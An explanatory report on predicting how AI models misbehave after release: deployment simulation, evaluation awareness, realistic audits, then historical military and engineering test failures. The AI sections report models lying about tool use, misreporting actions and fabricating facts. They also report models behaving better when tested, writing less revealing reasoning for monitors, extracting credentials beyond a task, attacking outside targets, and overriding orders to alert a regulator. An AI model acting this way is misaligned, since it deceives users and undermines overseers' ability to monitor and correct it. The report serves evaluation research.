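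The study would need about 600 requests in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a drop from 54% to 46%. Distinguishing two models that succeed on 44% and 46% of requests would take nearly 10,000 requests per model, although giving both models the same requests could reduce this. A study of realistic size could therefore measure the gap and separate strong models from weak ones, but ranking models with similar success rates would be difficult.

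It would also need more models than most existing comparisons include. With seven models, a rank correlation must reach about 0.79 to be statistically significant at the usual 5% level. The two rankings in RealSWE correlate at 0.89, which is above that threshold. The correlation for the six agents in VagueBench is 0.66, which would be too low even with seven. Both figures compare one test with another, so neither is direct evidence of how models rank in real use.

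Trials in medicine would need to measure different outcomes and take more caution. Researchers could compare patients who receive ordinary care with patients whose doctors also have an AI assistant, and track both diagnostic accuracy and the patients' health. A tool for the public would need a separate trial with people who have real symptoms, with clinicians ready to step in if the advice was dangerous.

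Models change so quickly that by the time a single trial is published, it may describe products that nobody uses any more. The researchers could therefore repeat the same procedure for each new generation. The first round would measure how far real results fall below benchmark scores, much as RealSWE yields its multiplier of 0.864. Before the next round, they would apply that correction to the new models' scores and publish the forecasts. If the forecasts came within a few points of the results in use, buyers could reasonably rely on corrected benchmark scores for that kind of work.

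## Whether misbehaviour after release can be forecast by simulating deployment

Developers rarely publish a forecast of how an AI system will behave in use and then check it. OpenAI has tried this for misbehaviour. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) replay real past conversations and have an unreleased model write the next reply. They use the share of replies that break a rule as their forecast of the share after release. A stress test can't supply this number directly, because it uses situations chosen for their difficulty rather than for how often they occur.

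### From old conversations to a forecast

Suppose OpenAI wants to forecast how GPT-5.4 will misbehave after release, while its customers still use GPT-5.2. The researchers randomly sample user messages from recent ChatGPT conversations that software has stripped of identifying details. They cut off each conversation after the sampled message. If a student asked three questions about an assignment, the sample might contain the first two questions, GPT-5.2's answers to them, and the third question. GPT-5.4 then answers the third question in an environment built to resemble the real product.

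An automated audit searches the new replies for kinds of misbehaviour that nobody had thought to track. The researchers add anything important to their list, write grading instructions for each behaviour, and freeze them. A grading model, GPT-5 Thinking, reads each conversation and labels only the last reply. After the release, the same grader uses the same instructions to label real GPT-5.4 conversations, and the researchers compare the rates of each behaviour in the two sets of conversations.

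The researchers write $r_c(X \to Y)$ for the rate of behaviour $c$ when model $X$ answers conversation openings from the deployment of model $Y$. In the example, the forecast is $r_c(5.4 \to 5.2)$, which they check against $r_c(5.4)$, the rate in real use.

The study used about 1.3 million conversations from August 2025 to March 2026, covering the reasoning ("Thinking") versions of GPT-5, GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4. Of the 20 behaviours it tracked, eleven were kinds of disallowed content, such as hate or help with violent crime, and the other nine were mostly kinds of dishonesty, such as inventing search results. The conversations came only from users who let OpenAI use their data to improve its models. They excluded business accounts, software that calls the model directly, and conversations with attached files, so the forecasts don't cover those uses.

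Freezing the instructions stops researchers from redefining a behaviour once they know the result, but it doesn't correct a bad grader. If the grader misses half the lies about tools, the forecast and the measured rate will both be half the true rate, and the forecast will look accurate. OpenAI had validated its graders for earlier safety reports, but several of the dishonesty categories depend on reading the model's written reasoning. Williams and colleagues acknowledge that relying on this reasoning would stop working if future models reasoned less openly.

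The method also simulates only one reply, in a conversation whose earlier answers came from another model. In real use, a flattering model would have written those earlier answers too, and the user might have reacted to them. The researchers say that simulating several turns didn't meaningfully improve their estimates in preliminary experiments.

### How accurate the forecasts were

For nine of the 20 behaviours, OpenAI already had a stress test consisting of real prompts that had made earlier models misbehave. Williams and colleagues compared simulation with these stress tests across three changes of model. When a behaviour's rate in use changed by a factor of at least 1.5, simulation predicted the direction correctly in 12 of 13 cases (92%) and the stress test in 7 (54%). With smaller changes included, simulation was correct in 20 of 27 cases and the stress test in 16. Across all 20 behaviours,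 simulation correctly predicted the direction of 84% of the larger changes.

Three of the stress test's six misses concerned extremism. Every model had a failure rate of 0.0% on those prompts, so the test could not predict any change. In actual use, the rate rose from 0.1 to 2.0 per 100,000 replies, fell to 0.8, and then rose to 4.6. In the ten cases that did not involve extremism, simulation was right nine times and the stress test seven. The two methods gave different answers in five of all 13 cases, and simulation was right in all five. If the methods were equally good, a split this one-sided would occur about 6% of the time, so the evidence for simulation's advantage is suggestive but weak.

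OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) reports that its forecasts of exact rates had a median error of a factor of 1.5, which for a true rate of 10 per 100,000 means a forecast of 15 or 6.7. Across the 60 forecasts for GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4, the correlation between predicted and actual rates was 0.91 on a logarithmic scale. This correlation is weak evidence of accuracy, because some behaviours are more than a hundred times as common as others, so almost any sensible forecast would correlate well. For GPT-5.4, the published forecasts have a correlation of about 0.88 with the actual rates, while simply using GPT-5.2's old rates as the forecast gives about 0.87.

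The table gives rates per 100,000 replies for eight of the 20 behaviours.

| Behaviour | GPT-5.2 in use | Forecast for GPT-5.4 | GPT-5.4 in use | Closer guess |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 | Forecast |
| Asking for needless confirmation | 45.0 | 22.6 | 17.6 | Forecast |
| Helping with violent crime | 25.0 | 15.9 | 15.9 | Forecast |
| Hate | 17.9 | 25.1 | 39.0 | Forecast |
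| Harassment | 56.0 | 36.5 | 63.4 | Old rate |
| Encouraging emotional reliance | 12.6 | 10.6 | 32.1 | Old rate |
| Fabricating facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 | Old rate |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 | Old rate |

Simulation correctly predicted a threefold increase in lying about tools. A developer would value such a warning before a release, but the researchers made the forecasts in this table when GPT-5.4 was already in use, though they had not seen the results. The forecast for calculator hacking, in which the model uses its web browser as a calculator while acting as if it had done a search, was 21 times too low. Assuming no change would have given an error of about threefold. Simulation also predicted a slight fall in replies that encourage emotional reliance, a harm that OpenAI has had particular reason to watch for since 2025, but the rate more than doubled.

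#### The comparison with assuming no change

Before GPT-5.4's release, the researchers registered a prediction that simulation would beat the assumption of unchanged rates. They scored each forecast $p$ by

$$-\frac{1}{N}\left[K\ln p + (N-K)\ln(1-p)\right],$$

where $K$ is the number of replies with the behaviour among $N$ sampled replies. A lower score is better. The formula punishes large underestimates of common behaviours most heavily. Simulation had the better score for 11 of the 20 behaviours but a slightly worse average. The test gave a p-value of 0.66, meaning that if the two methods were equally good, chance would produce a result at least this favourable to simulation 66% of the time.

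A few behaviours determined the average. Simulation's success in forecasting lies about tools almost exactly offset its failure in forecasting fabricated facts, and calculator hacking accounts for most of the remaining deficit. With only 20 behaviours, one bad forecast can cancel several good ones, so the average is weak evidence that simulation has no advantage, though it doesn't show that simulation has one either.

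Williams and colleagues report that simulation did better for behaviours whose rates changed a lot. Its forecast was closer to the actual rate than the old rate was for 8 of the 11 behaviours that changed by a factor of at least 1.5, and for 3 of the 9 that changed less. A developer doesn't know before release which group a behaviour will fall into, but can see how far the forecast is from the old rate. For GPT-5.4, the two differed by a factor of at least 1.5 for eight behaviours, and the forecast was closer for four of them. At this level of accuracy, a predicted jump gives the developer good reason to investigate but little reason to cancel a release.

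The researchers registered one set of forecasts on 6 March 2026, before the release. They then improved the simulation and registered new forecasts on 20 April, a day before anyone on the team looked at the results. They later found two mistakes. Correcting one strengthened the stress-test baseline. The other had made the old rate of fabricated facts appear to be 74 instead of 267.7.

| Forecasts | P-value against unchanged rates | P-value against the stress test |
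|---|---|---|
| 6 March, before release | 0.64 | 0.13 |
| 20 April, after release but before the team saw the results | 0.20 | 0.006 |
| After corrections | 0.66 | 0.047 |

The forecasts made before release didn't significantly beat either baseline. Williams and colleagues say the final result against the stress test shouldn't count as confirmation, even though it is significant at the usual 5% level, because they corrected the baseline after seeing the outcomes. That baseline was also easy to beat. The researchers converted stress-test scores into rates by fitting a line for each behaviour through just three earlier models. For help with non-violent crime, this gave a rate of 0.7 per 100,000, when the actual rate was 11.4.

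#### Finding new kinds of misbehaviour

Calculator hacking first appeared with GPT-5.1, before OpenAI was tracking it. When the researchers later ran their audit on a simulation of that release, it flagged the behaviour. This was the only significant new kind of misalignment they knew of in the ChatGPT conversations they studied, so the audit has been tested on only one such case.

For GPT-5.4, an audit of about 700,000 real conversations found no new kind of misalignment. The researchers conclude that none occurred more often than about once in 35,000 replies, because at that rate they would expect 20 cases in the sample, with only a 0.5% chance of fewer than ten. Their conclusion also assumes that the audit never misses a behaviour that appears at least ten times. A single success with a fairly common behaviour is little support for that assumption. OpenAI doesn't expect the method to measure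 behaviours rarer than one in 200,000 messages, and it still uses adversarial tests to look for rare, severe failures, which a random sample would usually miss.

### Environment error and input error

A forecast can be wrong because the simulated product differs from the real one, or because people ask the new model for different things. Williams and colleagues separated these errors by running GPT-5.4 again after its release, this time on openings from its own conversations. The overall error is then a product of two ratios:

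$$\frac{r(5.4)}{r(5.4 \to 5.2)} = \frac{r(5.4)}{r(5.4 \to 5.4)} \times \frac{r(5.4 \to 5.4)}{r(5.4 \to 5.2)}.$$

The first ratio on the right compares real and simulated replies to the same kind of openings, so it isolates the effect of the environment. The second keeps the model and environment fixed and changes only the openings. If the simulated environment makes a behaviour look ten times rarer than it is and the old openings make it look another two times rarer, the forecast is 20 times too low. If the old openings instead make it look twice as common, the errors partly cancel and the forecast is five times too low.

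The environment accounted for most of the largest errors, including the one for calculator hacking. With a perfect environment, the worst forecast for GPT-5.4 would have been wrong by a factor of about 2.5. The researchers suspect the main cause was that they generated replies with different software from the live product's, a problem they say they have since fixed. Such a mismatch could easily distort the forecast for calculator hacking, which depends on how the model uses its browser.

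This is encouraging for developers, because they can improve their own software but can't obtain future conversations in advance. It also explains why simulation predicted the direction of a change better than exact rates. To predict a direction, the researchers simulated both the old and the new model, so any distortion that affected both equally cancelled out.

Input error may have been small because GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 served the same kind of customers through the same product, and the two samples of conversations were only about six weeks apart. Williams and colleagues warn that their results aren't evidence about a release that gives a model major new abilities, since old conversations contain no requests to use them. Even without a new release, rates often varied more from week to week than from one model to the next, although OpenAI also changed the models' instructions during that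 time. The researchers now think sampling only the most recent conversations would be better.

### Whether the model recognises the test

Misbehaviour is hard to forecast if a model behaves better when it suspects a test. Williams and colleagues measured evaluation awareness in three ways, using GPT-5.2:

- **Detection.** A separate copy of the model reads a whole conversation and decides whether it came from a test or from real use.
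- **Stated awareness.** A monitor searches the model's written reasoning for explicit statements that someone is testing its alignment.
- **Metagaming.** A monitor looks for any reasoning about how someone will grade or oversee the model.

The detector classed 98.9–100% of the conversations in each group of conventional tests as tests. These groups included coding problems, maths questions and tests for deception. It also classed 5.4% of real conversations as tests, often because a user was trying out the model or had pasted in homework. The figure for simulated conversations was 5.1%. The detector's reasoning suggested that it usually recognised conventional tests by their format.

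A model that can detect a test when asked may not consider the possibility unprompted. In the two groups of alignment tests, GPT-5.2 stated that it was being tested in 1.2% and 26.8% of samples, and metagamed in 62% and 76%. In real conversations, the rates were 0.018% and 0.12%. The rates in simulated deployment were within a factor of 2.6 of the real ones on all three measures.

A simulation can forecast misbehaviour even if the model sometimes suspects a test, as long as it is about as suspicious in the simulation as in use. Suppose a model misbehaves in 1% of the conversations it thinks are real and 0.1% of those it thinks are tests. If it recognises 99% of a conventional test, evaluators will measure a rate of about 0.11%. If it suspects 5.1% of simulated conversations and 5.4% of real ones, it will misbehave in 0.954% of the simulated conversations and 0.951% of the real ones. The conventional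 test would understate the real rate by a factor of nearly nine, while the simulation's error would be less than 1%. This only works if the model is suspicious of the same kinds of conversation in both settings. If it became suspicious mainly when it had an opportunity to do serious harm, the simulation could match real use on average suspicion and still miss the worst behaviour.

These comparisons used GPT-5.2 on openings from its own conversations. A newer model might notice that the earlier answers don't sound like its own.

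### Simulating tools for coding agents

An agent's behaviour depends on what its tools return. A coding agent may make hundreds of tool calls in one task, reading files, running programs and sending requests to other services. Evaluators have to keep an unreleased model away from live systems, but the model can't complete these tasks without tools that respond.

OpenAI's answer is to have another language model invent what each tool would have returned. The researchers tested this on about 120,000 tasks that employees had given to Codex. They kept the conversation so far, had GPT-5.5 take over from GPT-5.4, and used GPT-5.4 to simulate the tools. The simulator had four aids:

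1. The original run, so that an identical command could get an identical result, including a failed connection.
2. A copy of the code as it was at the time, in which the simulator could run commands.
3. A database of real tool calls and responses.
4. Read-only access to some network services.

To measure realism, the researchers showed a GPT-5.4 judge a real and a simulated continuation of the same task and asked which was real. The realism win rate is the share of pairs in which the judge picks the simulated one as real, so a judge that can't tell them apart would give a rate of 50%. The win rate was 11.6% without the aids and 49.5% with all four. The researchers also tested the method by simulating GPT-5.4, and OpenAI reports that the simulated rates of misalignment matched those in real use "just about, within error bars".

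A win rate near 50% shows only that this judge couldn't tell the difference. The researchers improved the simulator against the judge over eight rounds. They also improved the judge between rounds, but a stronger model might still spot a difference. They used only tasks for which they could recover the full state of the code, and these may have been easier to simulate than the others.

Other simulations leave out more. *Screen Before You Serve* (2026) describes a simulation for testing customer-service agents, which ran 100 conversations in under ten minutes and exposed failed tool calls and a faulty server configuration before customers could encounter them. Tools that would change a record returned invented responses instead, so the developers couldn't test delays, lasting changes to data or the behaviour of the systems behind the tools. For example, an agent might pass by requesting the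 right refund, even if the real payment system would have issued it twice.

#### Astra in simulated office work

OpenAI has since used the method for its flagship model, Astra. For the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), it replayed 54,218 internal coding tasks with both Astra and its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. A monitor flagged serious misbehaviour, meaning actions that a reasonable user wouldn't expect and would strongly object to, in 34 of Astra's runs (0.063%) and 73 of Sol's (0.135%). In one case, an employee asked Astra to look into duplicate notifications, and it extracted a secret key from a running service and used it to read Slack messages. Astra had fewer flags overall, but it searched for credentials more often than Sol.

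A difference as large as 34 against 73 would rarely arise by chance, but it may overstate Astra's improvement. The monitor judged misalignment from the model's written reasoning, and OpenAI says Astra is less likely than Sol to write incriminating things in its reasoning. Some of the drop could therefore come from Astra revealing less. Astra's reasoning also showed evaluation awareness in 9.6% of the simulated runs, compared with 2.8% for Sol and 0.76% in the original runs, which came from several models. In the example above, a rise in suspicion from 0.76% to 9.6% would make the forecast about 8% too low. When OpenAI excluded every task in which either model had voiced suspicion, Astra still had about 57% fewer serious flags than Sol. The realism win rate was 42.6%, so a judge could identify the real run somewhat more often than by guessing.

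Ordinary office tasks also contain few of the situations in which Astra behaved worst. The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, gave Astra difficult simulated hacking exercises in which internet access seemed to be on by accident. Astra attacked outside targets in 60 of 499 runs when it had no instructions about whether the internet was off limits, and in 2 of 500 when the instructions prohibited internet use more clearly. Astra often considered that the environment might be a simulation, and the institute doesn't yet know how much this affected Astra's actions. A sample of internal coding tasks could easily contain nothing like these exercises, so a low rate of flags in the sample is weak evidence of how Astra would behave in them.

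### Forecasts from public conversations

Outside researchers can't replay ChatGPT conversations because OpenAI can't share them. Williams and colleagues therefore tried WildChat, a public collection of conversations from 2023 and 2024 whose users agreed to publication in return for free access to GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. They replayed 100,000 of these conversations with each of three newer models. Their predictions were off by a factor of 2.44 on average, compared with 1.75 when they used recent private data. When they used WildChat to predict which of two models would misbehave less, they were right 63.9% of the time.

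Some forecasts miss by much more than the average error suggests. *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?* (Sheahan and Carroll, 2026) extended the test to five models and found that 95% of the forecasts were within a factor of 11. That is precise enough to separate common behaviours from very rare ones, but not to tell whether a new model misbehaves twice as often as the last. Simulations using WildChat conversations did reproduce calculator hacking in GPT-5.1 at about the rate seen in use, although none of the original conversations could have contained that behaviour.

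Forecast errors for six kinds of agent-related misbehaviour, such as lying about tools or claiming to have finished unfinished work, were about 37 times as large as for the other kinds. About two thirds of the conversations in the WildChat sample had at most two user messages, and 3% contained only a greeting, so the sample includes little of the long, tool-heavy work in which such faults arise.

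Outsiders usually can't read a model's full reasoning. When Sheahan and Carroll hid this reasoning from the grader, the average error in forecasting misalignment rose only from a factor of 3.6 to 4.0, although forecasts of concealed uncertainty became about three times worse. An outside group could therefore run a rough version of the method for ordinary chat, but it couldn't check its forecasts without misbehaviour rates from the developer.

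Public conversations allow comparisons between companies. Sheahan and Carroll gave 10,000 conversation openings from WildChat to 15 models from four companies and had GPT-5.4 judge the replies. Eleven of these models also had scores from Petri, an open-source tool from Anthropic in which one model invents risky scenarios to test another. The two methods ranked 53 of the 55 pairs of models the same way. This may mean that everyday conversations reveal a general tendency that also matters when the stakes are high. But Sheahan and Carroll warn that Petri's overall scores may largely reflect ordinary faults, such as making things up, in which case the agreement is little evidence about severe ones. GPT-5.4 may also favour other OpenAI models when judging.

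### More realistic automated audits

Replaying ordinary conversations seldom gives a model the chance to sabotage research or conceal a crime. Evaluators who want to study such behaviour have to invent the situation, and models often notice that it is invented. In a Petri audit, an auditor model plays the users and tools while the target model responds. Ahlqvist, Guan and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Evaluation Realism with Inference-Time Compute and Deployment Scaffolds*, tried to make these audits harder to recognise as tests. The team included researchers from UK AISI and Anthropic.

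Their first technique, critique refinement, revises each of the auditor's moves, such as a user's message or a tool's output, before the target sees it. A copy of the target model criticises the auditor's draft, the auditor rewrites it, and another copy of the target picks the version that looks more like real use. In the main experiment, the auditor did this twice for each of four drafts, and the four winners were then compared in a knockout. The second technique, called DISH, runs the target inside a real coding harness such as Claude Code, while the auditor controls what the target reads.

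#### Gains and the remaining gap

Ahlqvist and colleagues also use a realism win rate, but their test is harder than OpenAI's. They show a copy of the target model a complete audit and a transcript of real use, usually on a different topic, and ask which is more realistic. An audit about an invented crisis can lose this comparison even if every tool response is perfect, because crises are unusual. OpenAI's judge compared two continuations of the same everyday task, so its 49.5% doesn't mean that OpenAI's simulation is more realistic than Ahlqvist and colleagues' best audit.

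| Target model | Win rate, standard audit | Win rate, critique refinement |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 10% | 26% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 2% | 7% |
| GPT-5.5 | 1% | 6% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 14% | 23% |

The targets also voiced suspicion less often, though GPT-5.5 had rarely done so before. Opus 4.8 still rated the real transcript as more realistic 93% of the time. In coding scenarios, DISH raised Sonnet 4.6's win rate from 9% to 21%, but its effect on most of the other models was too small to distinguish from chance. Using both techniques gave the highest win rate for every model in these scenarios.

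To find out how much of the gap came from the strange scenarios, the researchers had the auditor recreate 50 real coding sessions from the user's first message and compared each recreation with the original. The best single technique still won less than 20% of the time for Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.8, so the simulated surroundings were recognisable even when the task was ordinary. OpenAI's tool simulator could draw on the original run and code, while the auditor had to invent what came after the first message, which probably explains part of the difference.

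Critique refinement also needs extra computing. Using a similar amount to run the auditor for 235 turns instead of 30 revealed more worrying behaviour but made the audits less realistic. Which is better depends on whether evaluators are more concerned about missing a fault or being fooled by a model that behaves well when observed.

The win rates come from language-model judges, and nobody has checked their ratings of realism against human ones. A copy of the target model helps write the test and could in principle make it easier, though the researchers saw no sign of this. An audit can also become more realistic by dropping the situation it was meant to test. With GPT-5.5, a rating of how closely audits followed their instructions fell from 0.88 to 0.73 on a scale from 0 to 1. The gains in realism remained when the researchers counted only audits that had followed their instructions. Anthropic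 provided most of the computing for the study, which included its own models.

#### Different faults

In more realistic audits, overall scores for worrying behaviour rose for Sonnet 4.6, Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.5 Flash but fell for GPT-5.5. If models simply behaved better whenever they recognised a test, every model's score should have risen. The audits changed in much the same way for the models that the researchers examined in detail, becoming longer and more gradual, with less pressure and fewer openly harmful requests, but the models responded differently.

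Sonnet 4.6 more often went along with harm that came up in routine work. It clearly did this in 19 of roughly 150 audits, up from 4. In one, a law firm partner dismissed its objection, and it then drafted legal claims on grounds it had just called unsound in its own memo. Opus 4.8 more often misreported its work, and clear cases rose from 5 to 14. For example, it told a director that it had sent a compliance notice to two people, when it had no email tool and had only saved a file. The standard audits were usually too short and had too few tools for this to happen.

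Most of GPT-5.5's misbehaviour had been drastic action that nobody had asked for, and clear cases of this fell from 13 to 5. In one standard audit, it was monitoring emissions at a power station and found that the plant was reporting false figures. Managers ordered it to stand down, but it alerted the regulator anyway. In the realistic version, the plant had not exceeded any limit, the plant manager was available, and nobody told GPT-5.5 to stand down. It raised one authorised alert and left management to decide what to tell the regulator.

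The realistic audit never created an emergency, so the lower score doesn't show that GPT-5.5 would stay within its authority in a real one. A developer who switched entirely to realistic audits could mistake a lower score caused by the missing emergency for an improvement in the model. Keeping some blunt, implausible audits avoids this, but the developer then has to work out whether a model that behaved badly in them took the emergency seriously.

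## Military and organisational failures in environments that were known beforehand

Armed forces were preparing for one setting and fighting in another long before AI developers began running benchmarks. An American torpedo, an air-defence battery, the Israeli army, a space shuttle and a guided artillery shell all failed in environments that someone in the organisation knew about or had recorded. The cases differ in how clear the warnings were, why nobody acted on them in time, and how long the correction took.

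### The Mark 14 torpedo, 1941–43

American submarines entered the Second World War with the Mark 14, a torpedo they had never fired in combat. The Naval Torpedo Station at Newport, Rhode Island, had developed it for the Bureau of Ordnance, which supplied the Navy's weapons. *Torpedoes*, a chapter of the Navy's official history of the bureau, describes extensive trials at Newport that seemed to show the weapon was ready. But it ran about 10 feet too deep, its magnetic exploder was unreliable, and its contact exploder often failed on a direct hit.

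The trials left out much of what happens when a submarine attacks a ship. To recover its torpedoes, Newport replaced the warhead with a buoyant exercise head. The bureau later increased the explosive from 507 to 668 pounds, which made the real warhead heavier than the exercise head. In fleet exercises, crews aimed under the target to avoid damaging it, and nobody checked how far below it the torpedoes passed.

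Newport measured depth, but its recorder had the same fault as the torpedo. The Naval Submarine League explains that a torpedo senses its depth from water pressure, and that water flowing past a fast torpedo changes the pressure on its skin. The Mark 14's sensor was near the tail, where the pressure was too low for the true depth, so the torpedo steered deeper. The recorder was in the test head, where the pressure was too low by almost the same amount, so it showed the torpedo at the set depth. Lowering the recorder into still water would not have exposed the error, because the flow caused it. The error grows with the square of the speed, so it is almost twice as large at 46 knots as at 33.

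Firing a torpedo through a net measures its depth independently of the recorder, because the hole shows how deep it ran. Newport occasionally did this, but nets sag and drift, and when the two measurements disagreed, Newport believed the recorder.

Money explains some of these choices. A torpedo cost about $10,000, roughly as much as a fighter aircraft without its engine, and the Navy's entire budget averaged less than $350 million a year from 1923 to 1934. The Navy also feared using up its small stock of torpedoes, according to the Naval Undersea Museum.

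Secrecy made matters worse, especially for the magnetic exploder. The exploder was meant to sense a ship's effect on the Earth's magnetic field and detonate the torpedo under the unarmoured bottom of the hull. Until 1941, the Navy hid it even from the crews who would use it. According to the Naval Submarine League's *A New Perspective*, the Navy tested it live only twice before the war, both times in 1926. One torpedo passed under an old submarine without exploding, and the other sank it. One success in two attempts is compatible with a true success rate anywhere from 1% to 99%. Most later tests were done at about the same magnetic latitude, although the exploder worked less well near the equator, where the Earth's field is closer to horizontal.

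There were warnings as early as 1938, when half the torpedoes that a destroyer command fired off California malfunctioned. Many surfaced from 90 feet of water with mud on their heads, but the bureau's investigator gave more weight to signs of poor maintenance and rough handling. In 1939, the Newport station reported unexplained early explosions, and a visiting physicist told the bureau that the station's engineers weren't testing the exploder properly. Tests in October 1941 suggested that the Mark 14 ran four feet too deep, but nobody told the submarine commands until the following spring.

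#### Faults that hid one another

In combat, each fault hid the next. Crews could learn little about a torpedo's exploder when the torpedo passed far below the ship. Suppose each of the three faults independently spoiled half the shots. One shot in eight would succeed. Repairing the depth control would raise this to one in four, but crews would still see most shots fail and might doubt that the repair had worked.

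On 20 June 1942, submariners under Rear Admiral Charles Lockwood fired torpedoes through a fishing net in Western Australia and found that they ran about 11 feet too deep. The US Navy's Bureau of Ordnance criticised the method, but Admiral Ernest King, the head of the Navy, intervened. On 1 August, after further tests, the bureau told the fleet that the torpedoes ran 10 feet too deep. Submarines had fired more than 800 torpedoes in combat by the time of Lockwood's test, according to a television documentary quoted in *Mark XIV Torpedo Case Study* (Matthews, 2011).

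Once torpedoes ran at the right depth, crews noticed that many exploded before reaching the target. Submariners put the share at about 10%, and the bureau at no more than 2%. In the summer of 1943 (24 June or 24 July, depending on the history), Admiral Chester Nimitz ordered his submarines and destroyers to switch off the magnetic feature. The torpedoes then depended on the contact exploder, which was also faulty. On 24 July, the submarine *Tinosa* fired 15 torpedoes at a large Japanese tanker and claimed 12 hits, but only the first two salvos produced any explosions.

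Lockwood's men fired torpedoes at an underwater cliff in Hawaii and dropped dummy warheads onto steel plates. They found that the exploder failed most often on the best shots, which hit the target squarely. It had worked in a 33.5-knot torpedo, but the Mark 14 travelled at 46 knots and hit with almost twice the force, which bent the pins that guided the firing mechanism. Glancing hits were gentler and more likely to cause an explosion. Lighter parts solved the problem.

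By Matthews' count, correcting all three faults took 21 months of war. The trials that exposed them needed little more than a net, a cliff and some steel plates. In 1943, the bureau's chief ordered that no torpedo device enter service until it had been tested in conditions as close as possible to battle, a principle that US law on operational testing later applied to major weapons.

### The Patriot battery at Dhahran, 1991

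The US Army's Patriot system was built to shoot down Soviet aircraft and cruise missiles in Europe, moving often and running for only a few hours at each site. In the 1991 Gulf War, the batteries stayed in one place to defend bases and cities against Iraqi Scud missiles. On 25 February, a Scud hit a barracks near Dhahran in Saudi Arabia and killed 28 American soldiers. The Los Angeles Times' *Computer Blamed for Patriot Failure* reported that the Scud also wounded 97 people and that no Patriot was fired at it.

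GAO's *Patriot Missile Defense* (1992) traces the failure to the way the software handled time. Once the radar has detected a missile, the computer predicts where it will appear next and ignores everything outside that area, called the range gate. The prediction depends on the missile's speed and the time. The clock counted in tenths of a second, and the software had to convert the count into seconds. But a tenth has no exact binary form, just as a third has no exact decimal form, and the computer's registers held only 24 bits. If one bit was for the sign, leaving 23 for the fraction, each tick came out too short by

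$$\frac{0.8}{2^{23}} \approx 9.54 \times 10^{-8}\ \text{seconds}.$$

A hundred hours contain 3.6 million ticks, so the error grows to 0.343 seconds, which matches GAO's figure. Multiplying by a speed of 2,000 metres per second gives the shift in the range gate:

| Hours of continuous running | Clock error (seconds) | Shift in range gate (metres) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0034 | 7 |
| 8 | 0.0275 | 55 |
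| 20 | 0.0687 | 137 |
| 100 | 0.3433 | 687 |

The Patriot system lost its target once its range gate had shifted by half, which happened after about 20 hours of operation. The battery at Dhahran had been running for more than 100 hours. At the Scud speed GAO gives, 3,750 miles per hour, its gate would have shifted by about 575 metres, far too much to track the missile.

In a 1992 article in *SIAM News*, the mathematician Robert Skeel explained that programmers had improved the time conversion in some parts of the software but not in others. As a result, the clock errors at two radar readings no longer cancelled. A clock that was wrong by the same amount at both readings should have done little harm.

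The Army had learned of the problem two weeks before the attack:

- **11 February:** Israeli data showed the Patriot Project Office that the gate shifted by 20% after eight hours.
- **16 February:** The Army released corrected software.
- **21 February:** The office warned users about "very long run times" but did not say how long that was.
- **25 February:** The Scud hit the barracks.
- **26 February:** The corrected software reached Dhahran.

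The shift grows in proportion to time, so a 20% shift after eight hours becomes 50% after 20 hours. Officials didn't work this out, because they assumed that the Israeli experience was unusual and that nobody would run a battery long enough to lose a target. Restarting the system took 60 to 90 seconds and reset the clock. A message telling crews to do this every few hours could have protected them until the new software arrived, although a battery that tracked the Scud might still have failed to destroy it.

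The Israelis found the fault because they had attached data recorders to their Patriots. American commanders also had recorders but didn't use them because they feared the recorders would shut the system down. After the war, the Army ran an endurance test to look for other problems caused by running the system for long periods.

### Israel's army in Lebanon, 2006

Israel's army had fought Hezbollah, the Lebanese armed movement, for years before it withdrew from southern Lebanon in 2000. A Palestinian uprising began later that year, and much of the army turned to policing, with soldiers running checkpoints, patrolling towns and raiding houses. In July 2006, Hezbollah captured two Israeli soldiers in a cross-border raid, and Israel went to war against an opponent it knew well.

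The Winograd Commission, Israel's official inquiry, concluded in its 2007 interim report that the army had not been ready. Some political and military leaders believed that the era of large wars was over and that the ground forces would mainly face low-intensity conflicts. The commission also criticised the chief of staff, Dan Halutz, for not telling ministers about serious shortcomings in the army's readiness for a large ground operation.

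According to the Modern War Institute at West Point, Israeli soldiers expected a few disorganised and poorly equipped terrorists but met disciplined units with modern anti-tank weapons and a plan to defeat Israel's strengths. David Johnson of the RAND Corporation argues in *Hard Fighting* (2011) that the army had lost skills that policing doesn't exercise, especially the coordination of tanks, infantry, artillery and aircraft. Soldiers can run a checkpoint well for years without calling for artillery, so success in policing gave commanders little sign of the decline.

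The 2006 war between Israel and Hezbollah ended after 34 days with about 120 Israeli soldiers dead and Hezbollah still able to fire rockets. The Israeli army then went back to training for larger battles and performed better in Gaza at the end of 2008. But Hamas was a weaker opponent than Hezbollah, so Gaza was an easier test.

### The Challenger launch, 1986

NASA launched the space shuttle *Challenger* on 28 January 1986, after a freezing night in Florida. It broke apart 73 seconds later, and all seven people on board died. Hot gas had escaped through a joint in one of the booster rockets, which Morton Thiokol had built. Two rubber O-rings sealed each joint. At ignition, the pressure widened the gap between the metal parts, and the rings had to spring out quickly enough to keep it sealed.

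Thiokol's bench tests in 1985 had shown that cold rubber springs back slowly. A ring at 100°F (38°C) stayed in contact with the metal. At 75°F (24°C), it lost contact for 2.4 seconds, and at 50°F (10°C), it had not regained contact after ten minutes. The coldest joints on any earlier flight had been at 53°F (12°C), and hot gas had leaked past some of their seals. The Rogers Commission, the presidential inquiry into the accident, estimated that the coldest part of *Challenger*'s failed joint was at about 28°F (−2°C).

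On the evening before the launch, Thiokol's engineers recommended waiting until the joints were at least as warm as 53°F. NASA managers challenged their evidence, and Thiokol's managers withdrew the recommendation. Part of the difficulty was that one flight at 75°F had also suffered damage, so among the damaged flights alone, temperature didn't seem to matter. The commission's 1986 report showed what happens when the undamaged flights are included:

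| Joint temperature | Flights | Flights with O-ring damage |
|---|---|---|
| 63°F (17°C) or below | 4 | 4 |
| 66°F (19°C) or above | 20 | 3 |

If temperature made no difference, the four coldest flights would all be among the seven damaged ones only about 0.3% of the time. NASA and Thiokol had the records to make this comparison but hadn't done so. Even with it, they couldn't have predicted exactly what would happen 25 degrees below their previous experience.

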